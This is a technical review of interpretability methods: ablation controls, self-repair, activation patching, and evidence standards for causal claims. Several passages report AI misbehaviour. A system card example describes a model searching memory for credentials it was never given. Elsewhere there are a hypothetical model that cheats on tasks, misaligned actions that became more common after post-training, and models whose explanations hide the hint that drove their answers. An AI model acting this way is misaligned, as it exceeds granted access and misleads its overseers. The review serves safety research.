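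Zhou used stricter controls than random features. One set of control neurons came from the same layers as the fear neurons and had average activations within about 10% of theirs. Another was selected by repeating the entire procedure with shuffled labels. Removing control neurons had almost no effect on recognition. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same idea to whole blocks of a vision model, using controls that disturb the state by the same amount as ablating the block but are unrelated to what the block computed.

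Most of the loss appeared only near full removal, so a tester who stopped at a factor of 0.5 might have concluded that the neurons were unimportant. Their importance also depended on the task. When the model assessed earthquake damage, adding a fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, but the 256 neurons did not contribute to this increase.

### Self-repair

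Suppose a feature adds 2 units of evidence for an answer. A tester removes it, but later layers restore 1.4 units, so the measured loss is 0.6 units and the feature looks less than a third as important as it was. If the tester repeats the removal while holding the later layers at their original outputs, the measured loss is the full 2 units.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network and might be expected to teach it to cope when parts are missing.

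Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) found that self-repair after an ablation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the final normalisation. If an ablation shortens the state by 5%, normalisation enlarges everything that remains by about 5%, including the other evidence for the answer. The other is a small set of neurons that normally erase part of a component's output, and erase less when that component is removed.

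In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such compensation can hide the effect of a removal. They tested GPT-2-small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, do much of the copying of the right name. Removing all three changed the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

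Their method for finding backups removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after the main heads are gone, and ranks candidates by how much the effect of removal grows. It identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

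Ahmad and colleagues question whether the later components react to the removal at all. In their account, these components oppose the feature all the time, and removing the feature also removes what they were opposing. In the example, a counterweight subtracts 1.4 units whenever the feature adds 2, so the feature's net contribution was only ever 0.6. Full removal can't distinguish this from a dormant backup, but partial removal can. Suppose the backup switches on only when the feature falls below half its strength:

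| Feature's strength | Evidence lost with a counterweight | Evidence lost with a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false, varying the dose on one or two key neurons in each. These neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

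This is good evidence for counterweights in that task, but Ahmad and colleagues selected components with a visible link to words such as "true" and "false", and measured a single answer token. In GPT-2-small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. The other three did not, so dormant backups may exist too.

In Geneformer, Kendiukhov found that removing two related features together did 0.74 times as much damage as the sum from removing each alone, and removing three together did 0.59 times as much. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but a backup produces the opposite pattern, as in GPT-2-small, where joint removal did more damage than the sum. A ratio below 1 can also arise when a computation needs both features. Removing either one then destroys the result, so removing the second adds no damage and the ratio is 0.5.

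### What a null result can mean

| Why removal might change nothing | How to check |
|---|---|
| The feature was silent on the test inputs | Record its values and test inputs where they are high |
| The replacement was close to the original value | Record how far the value moved and try another replacement |
| The direction misses part of the concept | Train a new probe on the states after removal |
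| Later layers recompute the feature | Read its value at later layers, then remove it there too |
| Other components compensate | Hold later components at their original outputs, or remove suspected backups as well |
| The behaviour had no room to change, or the test was too small | Measure log-odds and report a confidence interval |
| The model doesn't use the feature for this behaviour | Rule out the other explanations and report the largest effect the data allow |

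The third explanation is especially likely when the direction comes from a probe. Projecting out $d$ leaves a mean difference of $\Delta\mu - (d \cdot \Delta\mu)\,d$, which is zero only if $d$ points along the mean difference. In the two-entry example, the mean difference was (1, 0) and the probe pointed along (1, −0.9). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of (0.45, 0.50), so the first entry keeps 45% of its original difference. A new probe could still detect truth, with an AUROC of 0.63. If the output is the first entry plus twice the second, the gap between true and false statements grows from 1.00 to 1.44.

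Finding out whether the model uses the remaining signal takes a further intervention.

### When removing and adding do the same thing

If a feature works like a volume control, turning it down and turning it up should have opposite effects. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks, on 40% when a tester removes the feature and on 42% when the tester doubles it. Removal and doubling change the value by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the tester can split the response into two parts:

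$$\text{directional} = \frac{R_{\text{double}} - R_{\text{remove}}}{2}, \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{R_{\text{double}} + R_{\text{remove}}}{2}$$

The responses are +22 and +20 points, so the directional part is 1 point and the shared part is 21. A tester who only doubled the feature would conclude that it promotes cheating, while one who only removed it would conclude that it prevents cheating. More likely, any change to the feature disrupts something else, such as the reasoning that normally stops the model from cheating. If changing control features with similar activations increases cheating by the same amount, the disruption isn't specific to this feature.

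Changes in behaviour with the same sign can also have different causes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a transcript in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Steering either towards or away from a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made this search less common. When steered away from the feature, the model didn't think of the search and used ordinary methods. When steered towards it, the model called the task unsafe and refused. The outputs were still coherent at these strengths.

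Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such features made the bad action more common, while stronger steering led mostly to refusals. Counting refusals separately revealed the difference, which the rate of credential searches alone would have hidden.

### A necessity check for safety probes

Developers may want to use one direction both to detect a bad behaviour and to suppress it. Neither the probe's accuracy nor a steering sweep shows that removing the direction will stop the behaviour. A necessity check tests this directly:

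1. Extract the direction from one set of examples and confirm on new ones that it detects the behaviour.
2. Project it out at every token while the model answers separate test prompts.
3. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's rate, and repeat the removal with control directions.
4. Treat the direction as a way to suppress the behaviour only if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero, the controls do clearly less, and the model's other abilities survive.

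The check needs enough prompts to distinguish a real drop from noise. If the rate falls from 40% to 30%, 200 independent prompts per condition give a 95% confidence interval for the drop of about 1 to 19 points. With 50 prompts per condition, the interval is about −9 to 29 points, which includes zero, so the direction fails the check.

The mean difference is a better first choice than the probe's weights because removing it makes the two class averages equal, but it can still leave much of the concept in place. Suppose that, in the training data, true statements average 1 unit higher than false ones in an entry that encodes truth and 3 units higher in an entry that encodes length. The mean difference then points along (1, 3). Projecting it out of the state of a short true statement, (1, 0), leaves (0.9, −0.3), so 90% of the truth signal survives. The test prompts should therefore include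 cases where the concept appears without correlated properties such as length.

If the behaviour persists after the feature is removed, that doesn't disprove a causal role, because the model may have compensated for the loss. The reason it persists matters less to a developer who wants to suppress it, because removing that direction at that site didn't work.

A pass also applies only to the version of the model tested. Anthropic reports in the same system card that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researchers were trying to explain why some misaligned actions had become more common, and couldn't attribute the changes simply to features becoming more or less active. They measured causal effects by steering with features, not removing them, and gave no figure for how often the effects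 changed. A developer who relies on a direction to suppress a behaviour should still repeat the check after each round of training, even if the probe's accuracy hasn't changed.

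## Patching: copying the feature's value from another input

Patching replaces a feature's value with one from another input, as resampling ablation does. The tester chooses that input, rather than drawing it at random, so that they know what the answer should become. Patching comes closer than any other intervention to testing whether the model's own variation in a feature changes its behaviour.

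### One pair of sentences

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe patching in terms of two inputs, a source that supplies the state and a base that receives it.

1. Run the model on the source, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the hidden state at one layer and token.
2. Run it on the base, "The Colosseum is in", and overwrite the state at the same place with the saved one.
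3. Let the remaining layers run, and see whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

The response is usually the change in the log-odds of the source's answer against the base's answer. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are −3 on the base and +3 on the source. Swapping in the whole source sentence raises them by 6, the total effect. If a patch raises them from −3 to +1.5, its effect is 4.5, or 75% of the total.

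Patching the states of all tokens at one layer reproduces the total effect exactly, because the later layers then receive only the source's states. Patching the last state before the output also reproduces it exactly. Patching a single token in an earlier layer can have a much smaller effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used pairs of short film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the model's verdict about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the output still depended on the other word.

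### Copying only the feature's value

The earlier patching formula copied the feature's whole value. With a fraction $t$, the tester can add to the base only part of the source-minus-base difference that lies on the direction $d$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + t\,(d \cdot \Delta)\,d, \qquad \Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

For example, let the direction again be (0.6, 0.8, 0), the base state (2, 1, 5) and the source state (1, 0, 4). The feature's value is 2.0 in the base state and 0.6 in the source state, so $d \cdot \Delta$ is −1.4.

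| Fraction copied | Feature's value | Patched state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | (2, 1, 5) |
| 0.25 | 1.65 | (1.79, 0.72, 5) |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | (1.58, 0.44, 5) |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | (1.37, 0.16, 5) |
| 1 | 0.6 | (1.16, −0.12, 5) |

The fraction is the dose, and the model itself produced the values at both ends, so the tester doesn't have to work out whether a push of 5% of the residual length is large for this feature. The values in between may not be natural. If true statements cluster around 2.6 and false ones around 0.6, there may be hardly any inputs that produce a value of 1.6.

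Even at a fraction of 1, the state as a whole may still be unnatural, because patching only ensures that the feature's value is natural. In the last row of the table, the second entry is −0.12, although it was 1 in the base and 0 in the source. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is almost unavoidable. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and a tester combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough pairs, copying coordinates will produce states outside any region of natural states except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

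Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the patched state always stays within the ball that has the base and source states at opposite ends, so the edit is never longer than the difference between two real states. Patching therefore can't overwhelm the prompt's effect as a huge steering dose can. But even a short edit can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive.

### An idle pathway that gives the right answer

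The patching example at the end of the first section is based on work by Makelov and colleagues, whose own network has three hidden units and outputs its input. The input sets the first unit, but that unit's output weight is 0, so it varies without affecting the output. The second unit has an output weight of 2 and would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0. The input also sets the third unit, which has an output weight of 1 and passes the input to the output.

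With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| What the tester copies | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), and its part along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0). As in the earlier example, copying this part changes the second unit because the states differ in the ignored first unit. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit still has its old value. A finer dose-response curve wouldn't expose this, because copying a fraction $t$ along either the diagonal or the third unit gives an output of $1 + 4t$.

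Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on the name task from the previous section, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answers as intended. They trained one direction in the hidden units of an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and another in the residual stream just after the MLP layer.

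| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output weights respond to | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads respond to | 127.5% | 63.1% |

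A fall of 100% means that the average preference has disappeared. Patching the MLP direction reduced the preference for the right name by almost half, but copying the layer's entire state slightly strengthened it. The direction also lost most of its effect when the part that the output weights ignore was removed. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no influence on its output.

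The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation. They recommend looking for features in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their best argument uses the three-unit network. The test from the table above keeps only the part of a direction that the output weights respond to. They apply it to the third unit, which carries the input to the output, and this unit also fails, keeping just 20% of its effect.

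They add in a footnote that rescaling that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the loss even larger, but rescaling removes the loss. With a single output, the rescaled part always points along the output weights, so patching along it restores the full effect for both the third unit and the diagonal. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit. The test therefore can't distinguish the working unit from the idle pathway with rescaling, and ranks them the wrong way round without it. The test is less trivial in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs, but failing it is weak evidence by itself.

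Wu and colleagues also show that which pathway counts as idle depends on the choice of axes. If the axes for the first two units are replaced by the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it, the network computes $x - x + x$. The diagonal then carries a full copy of the input, and the perpendicular direction cancels it. A patch along the diagonal changes that copy but not the one that cancels it. Makelov and colleagues had already noted this and call the distinction artificial in the small network. They argue that in a transformer, such a change of axes would have to mix different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also doubt that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are common. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found an even more effective direction, so such a direction can't be evidence of something that this layer learned.

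The experimental evidence is more modest than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues interpret a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything, since some of their own work reached about 85%. They also object that the preference measure can halve without changing any answers, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a task and that three with this effect would together reliably change the answer.

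In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made a larger model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one answer, as Wu and colleagues point out.

The two sides agree on more than the papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got success rates of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call an effect that the network could produce but normally doesn't. A tester who wants to know whether the MLP normally gives the model information about which name came first will learn more from the −8% result of patching the MLP's whole state than from either name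 for the 46.7% result.

### The whole state as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general method. Patching the whole state involves no learning or selection, so its effect is what the network itself passes on through that location. They then ask how patching one part of the state can have a larger effect than patching all of it.

Let $g$ hold the change in the log-odds per unit change in each entry of the state. For small changes, patching the whole state has an effect of $g \cdot \Delta$, and patching along $d$ has an effect of $(g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If the directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular and together span the whole space, then

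$$\sum_j (g \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = g \cdot \Delta$$

The parts add up to the whole no matter how the tester chose them. One part can exceed the whole only if the other parts together have a negative effect.

Suppose the source differs from the base by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the output depends equally on both entries, so $g = (1, 1)$. A tester patches along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$, 22.5 degrees from each.

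| What the tester copies | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Halfway direction | (0.85, 0.35) | 1.21 |
| Everything else | (0.15, −0.35) | −0.21 |

The extra 0.21 comes from raising the second entry, which is the same in the base and the source. The remainder has a negative effect only because it would bring that entry back down. The two inputs differ along the direction (1, 0), which has an effect of exactly 1. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the feature better.

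If $g$ points the same way for every pair, the largest effect that one direction can have, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and the average difference. This gives 1.21 at 45 degrees. At the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, which gives 3.3. In the three-unit network the angle is 72 degrees, so patching along the best direction would produce an output of 9.3, even though the source's own output is 5.

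### What the training objective adds

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable and therefore rewards directions that overshoot. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's main example, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and chooses between "great" and "terrible". At the last state, the trained direction moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the whole review did.

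They repeated this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction had an effect clearly above the total effect, and DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of them. The median result was 1.6 to 3.0 times the total effect, depending on the model. They then trained from the same initial directions but changed the objective to a squared error that is smallest when the patch matches the total effect. The trained directions then had effects a median of 3% away from the total effect, so most of the excess came from the original objective.

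Inside the network, the reference has to be measured, so Tanyel and Ayvaz patch the whole state of one part of the sentence, alone or together with one other part, whichever has the larger effect. The table gives the effects at four places in the film review as multiples of the total effect. The last column shows how much of the trained direction's effect disappeared when they held the later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run.

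| Place | Whole state | Trained direction | Removed by holding attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Last state | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

Copying the whole state at "cherished" shows that the word carries about a tenth of the sentiment by layer 10. A tester who saw only the 0.86 from patching the feature there would conclude that it carries most of it. The feature patch works mainly by increasing the last word's attention to "cherished", which copying the whole state hardly does.

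Across six small models, patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the answer although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were tiny, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect. Training DAS with a squared error to match the total effect still overshot the whole state's effect inside the network, because patching a single place normally produces only part of the total effect. Training it to match the whole state's effect at the same place brought the two effects close together.

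Mean differences, which involve no such training, also had an effect close to that of the whole state. Summed over all places outside the name task, their effect was 0.88 times as large, and the average gradient's was 0.93 times as large. The direction halfway between the mean difference and the average gradient had 2.11 times the effect of the whole state, so a result can be inflated without training.

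A larger effect can thus be weaker evidence that the model uses a feature. If patching the whole state has an effect of 0.10, a mean difference with an effect of 0.09 may describe what the model does there, but a trained direction with an effect of 0.86 must get most of its effect from something else. Ranking methods by effect size favours the trained direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods this way, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for patching the whole state. Counting changed answers can hide the problem, because two patches that both flip every answer get the same score.

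The reference is limited too, because it measures the size of an effect and can't show whether a direction represents the feature. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than patching its whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Conversely, the diagonal in the three-unit network would pass this comparison, because it has the same effect as the whole state. Patching one component at a time would reveal the problem. If the first two units were an MLP layer and the third were the residual stream, copying the whole MLP state would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

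The reference can also be too low, because it misses effects that occur only when three or more parts of the sentence change together. The theory holds only for small changes, and at 4,894 places inside the models, at least one trained direction exceeded the maximum the theory predicts. The experiments tested patching, but not steering or ablation, on base models without chat training.

### When an unnatural state matters

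Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states altered by three methods: patching with a mean difference, rebuilding states with an SAE, and DAS. All three moved the states away from the natural distribution. Whether this shift undermines a result depends on what later layers do with it and on what the tester claims.

Patching a feature's value may create a combination with other features that never occurs naturally, but this does not undermine most claims about behaviour if the change does not affect later layers. For example, if later layers respond only to whether the value is positive, they work as before when a patch changes it from 3 to 1.

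The paper's harmful example is a small classifier that answers A when the total activity of three hidden units is above zero, and B otherwise. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Each answer has two natural states. The tester subtracts the mean B state from the mean A state and adds the result to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
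| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B plus mean difference, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B plus mean difference, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change to A as intended. In the first case, the change runs through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so this success is no evidence of how the classifier normally recognises A. In the second case, the change runs through unit 1, which natural A states also use.

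Activity in unit 3 can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context signal to the classifier. A context signal of 0.9 never produces C without the patch, but it does once the patch switches on unit 3. Someone who tested only weaker signals would miss this effect.

One proposed safeguard moves each altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states before the model continues. In the example, both cases become (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and no longer produce A, so the safeguard also removes the success that used an ordinary unit. Grant and colleagues suggest instead penalising trained directions for producing states far from natural states that have the intended feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the states closer without lowering accuracy, but Grant and colleagues caution that closer states can still activate hidden pathways.

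### Testing the detectors on planted pathways

In an ordinary model nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so it is hard to test a detector for them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt and respond only when an intervention pushes later layers into unusual states. Switching them off shows which successes depended on them. The study covered 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and choosing "he" or "she" to match a person.

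The obvious way to detect successes that used a planted pathway is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural states. This detector's AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, which is worse than chance, and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Patched states were often closer to natural states in these successes than in genuine ones, perhaps because the planted pathway let a small change alter the model's decision.

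Liu and Chen's own detector uses later layers instead. It repeats the patched run while holding each later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The detector's AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. These scores overstate the detector's accuracy, because for some pathways holding the neurons in range is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

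Liu and Chen also planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. On the three larger models, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the neurons' joint activity back towards natural examples raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but on the pronoun task it was still only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2-small, so the problem remains unsolved.

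Training made wrong-mechanism successes much more common. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly from planted pathways of the easily detected kinds. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced this share in GPT-2-small from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped less when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions carrying most of the genuine signal. With the same kinds of pathway, it lowered the success rate on the pronoun task from 34.5–66% to 17–41%, but at least 92% of the remaining successes came mainly from the planted pathways.

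In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the verb task did. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring because the check can miss successes that use the wrong mechanism. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of these when single neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss routes through attention, which carried about half of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured inside the network.

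### Comparisons to report with a patch

| Comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The whole state at the same place, alone and together with another part of the sentence | How much of the effect the model itself carries through that place |
| The whole state of the component that contains the direction, such as an MLP layer | An effect that runs through a normally idle pathway |
| The mean difference, patched at the same place | How much a trained direction adds |
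| Several fractions between 0 and 1 | Whether the answer changes gradually or only near one end |
| Base and source exchanged | Whether the patch works in both directions |
| A source with the same feature value as the base | Whether copying from any other sentence changes the answer |
| Attention held at the weights of the unpatched run | An effect that comes from redirecting attention |
| Later neurons held within their natural ranges | An answer that depends on activity absent from natural runs |
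| Pairs with new wording and new answers | A direction that fits only its training pairs |

The comparison with the whole state needs no training and only a few extra runs per pair, so there is little reason to leave it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the direction's effect to the whole state's effect, with a confidence interval. If the interval lies above 1, the excess comes from the choice of direction and isn't additional evidence about the model. A ratio below 1 doesn't count against the direction, because the feature may be only one of several things the state carries. If the whole state has no clear effect, the tester shouldn't conclude that the model uses that place, even if the direction has a large effect.

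## What evidence each causal claim requires

Patching, steering and removal test different causal claims, but researchers often describe the result of one test in words that fit another. To prevent this, three proposals from 2026 recommend that researchers state their assumptions, match their wording to their evidence, and run a control that tests the specific inference they want to draw.

### Stating the assumptions

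When a patch changes an answer, the tester can conclude that the patched direction normally produces the behaviour only by assuming that the patch didn't work through an idle pathway. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions and usually state them at the start of a paper. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. Their proposal has five requirements:

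1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

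In a second audit, two coders read only the titles, abstracts and publication details of 30 papers. Lin and Liu report that none of the papers has a section on identification assumptions, but the coders couldn't have determined that from the abstracts. The coders agreed only a little more often than chance on how well the papers disclosed assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 papers put a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

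The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A more serious weakness is that a paper can meet the fourth requirement by naming a finding that would refute an assumption, without looking for that finding.

### Averages and single inputs

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, a probe supports the claim "refusal is decodable from this layer", while an intervention supports "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions". A claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt needs evidence about that prompt, not just an average over many prompts.

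Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests, and removing a feature lowers this to 50. The removal may have stopped 30 refusals and started none, or stopped 50 and started 20. The feature was therefore necessary for between 30 and 50 of the 80 refusals, but the average doesn't show which ones. A patch that raises the average refusal rate provides even less evidence about necessity.

A tester can rerun a network on the same prompt with the feature removed, so Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic in considering claims about single inputs largely unverifiable. It is still difficult to decide what to hold fixed. Because of self-repair, a refusal may survive when later layers can respond to the removal but disappear when those layers are held fixed. Anyone who claims that a feature is necessary should therefore specify the prompt and what the tester held fixed.

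Joshi and colleagues suggest checking that a steering direction works on other kinds of text, has specific effects, and combines predictably with other interventions before claiming that a model computes with it.

### A control for each inference

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what produced the answer. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert.

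Eftekharizadeh then found directions that encoded which option the expert had named. One test erased the state's value along such a direction, and another swapped in the value from a prompt where the expert named a different option. The response was the change in the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the expert's choice. The claim that explanations depend on the expert's choice had to meet three conditions:

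- The confidence interval for the direction's effect excludes zero.
- A control direction has less than half that effect, even at the upper end of the ratio's 95% interval.
- The control's own effect lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

The two controls were a random direction matched to how hidden states vary and a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels.

In Qwen3-8B, swapping the value had an effect of 0.000116, with an interval from 0.000008 to 0.000224. The interval excludes zero, but the effect is only about 0.01% of the natural effect. The model failed the comparison with controls in 10 of 12 combinations of intervention, control and random seed. The paper reports that controls had 12.6 to 53.8 times the effect of the real direction, but those ratios come from the erasure test, where the real direction's effect was indistinguishable from zero, and Eftekharizadeh's own rule is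 not to interpret a ratio in that case.

Llama-3.2-3B shows more clearly why the choice of control matters. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study and clearly larger than the random control's with all three seeds. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61–76% of that effect. Some of this similarity may come from overlap between the two directions, which SteerCheck found to be common with shuffled labels.

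A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all three conditions when values were swapped, with an effect of 0.00047. However, the swap changed the state about 3 times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled one, and about 12 times as much as along the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this imbalance, and draws no causal conclusion.

The pass also shows two gaps in the standard. It sets no minimum effect, so an effect only 0.05% the size of the natural one can qualify. Its third condition is also too loose, because the limit of 0.10 is about 35 times the largest effect the study found. A tester who adopts the standard should also decide in advance the smallest effect that matters. The standard's rule for failures is worth keeping. Under that rule, a failed test means "not established" for that direction, place and strength, and does not show that the model makes no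 use of the information.

### The four claims and their tests

A researcher could follow Lin and Liu's rules without running a control, or use Joshi and colleagues' recommended wording for an effect that any random perturbation would produce, so the proposals work best together. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest grading the evidence for each claim rather than for the whole paper. This is useful because the same experiment might be strong evidence that a feature can control behaviour but weak evidence about the model's normal computation.

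The table applies this to the four claims from the first section, with refusal as the example.

| Claim | Required tests | Result that counts against it | Wording it permits | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is readable | Probe accuracy on new examples, compared with a classifier that sees only the text | The probe does no better than the text classifier | "A linear probe can read refusal at this layer" | Published |
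| Changing it changes the behaviour | Steering or patching on new prompts, control directions at matched doses, and measures of broken text and other side effects | Controls have as large an effect, or broken text explains the change | "Pushing along this direction makes refusal more common" | Published |
| The model uses it in normal running | Patching natural values between matched inputs in both directions, the whole-state patch as a reference, and removal with a check for compensation | Natural changes in value have less than a preset minimum effect, even after the check for compensation | "The model's own variation in this feature affects refusal" | Synthesis |
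| It carries most of the effect | The tests for normal use, plus the share of the effect lost when the feature alone is neutralised and the share restored when it alone is put back | The confidence interval for either share lies below 50% | "This feature carries about 70% of the effect" | Synthesis |

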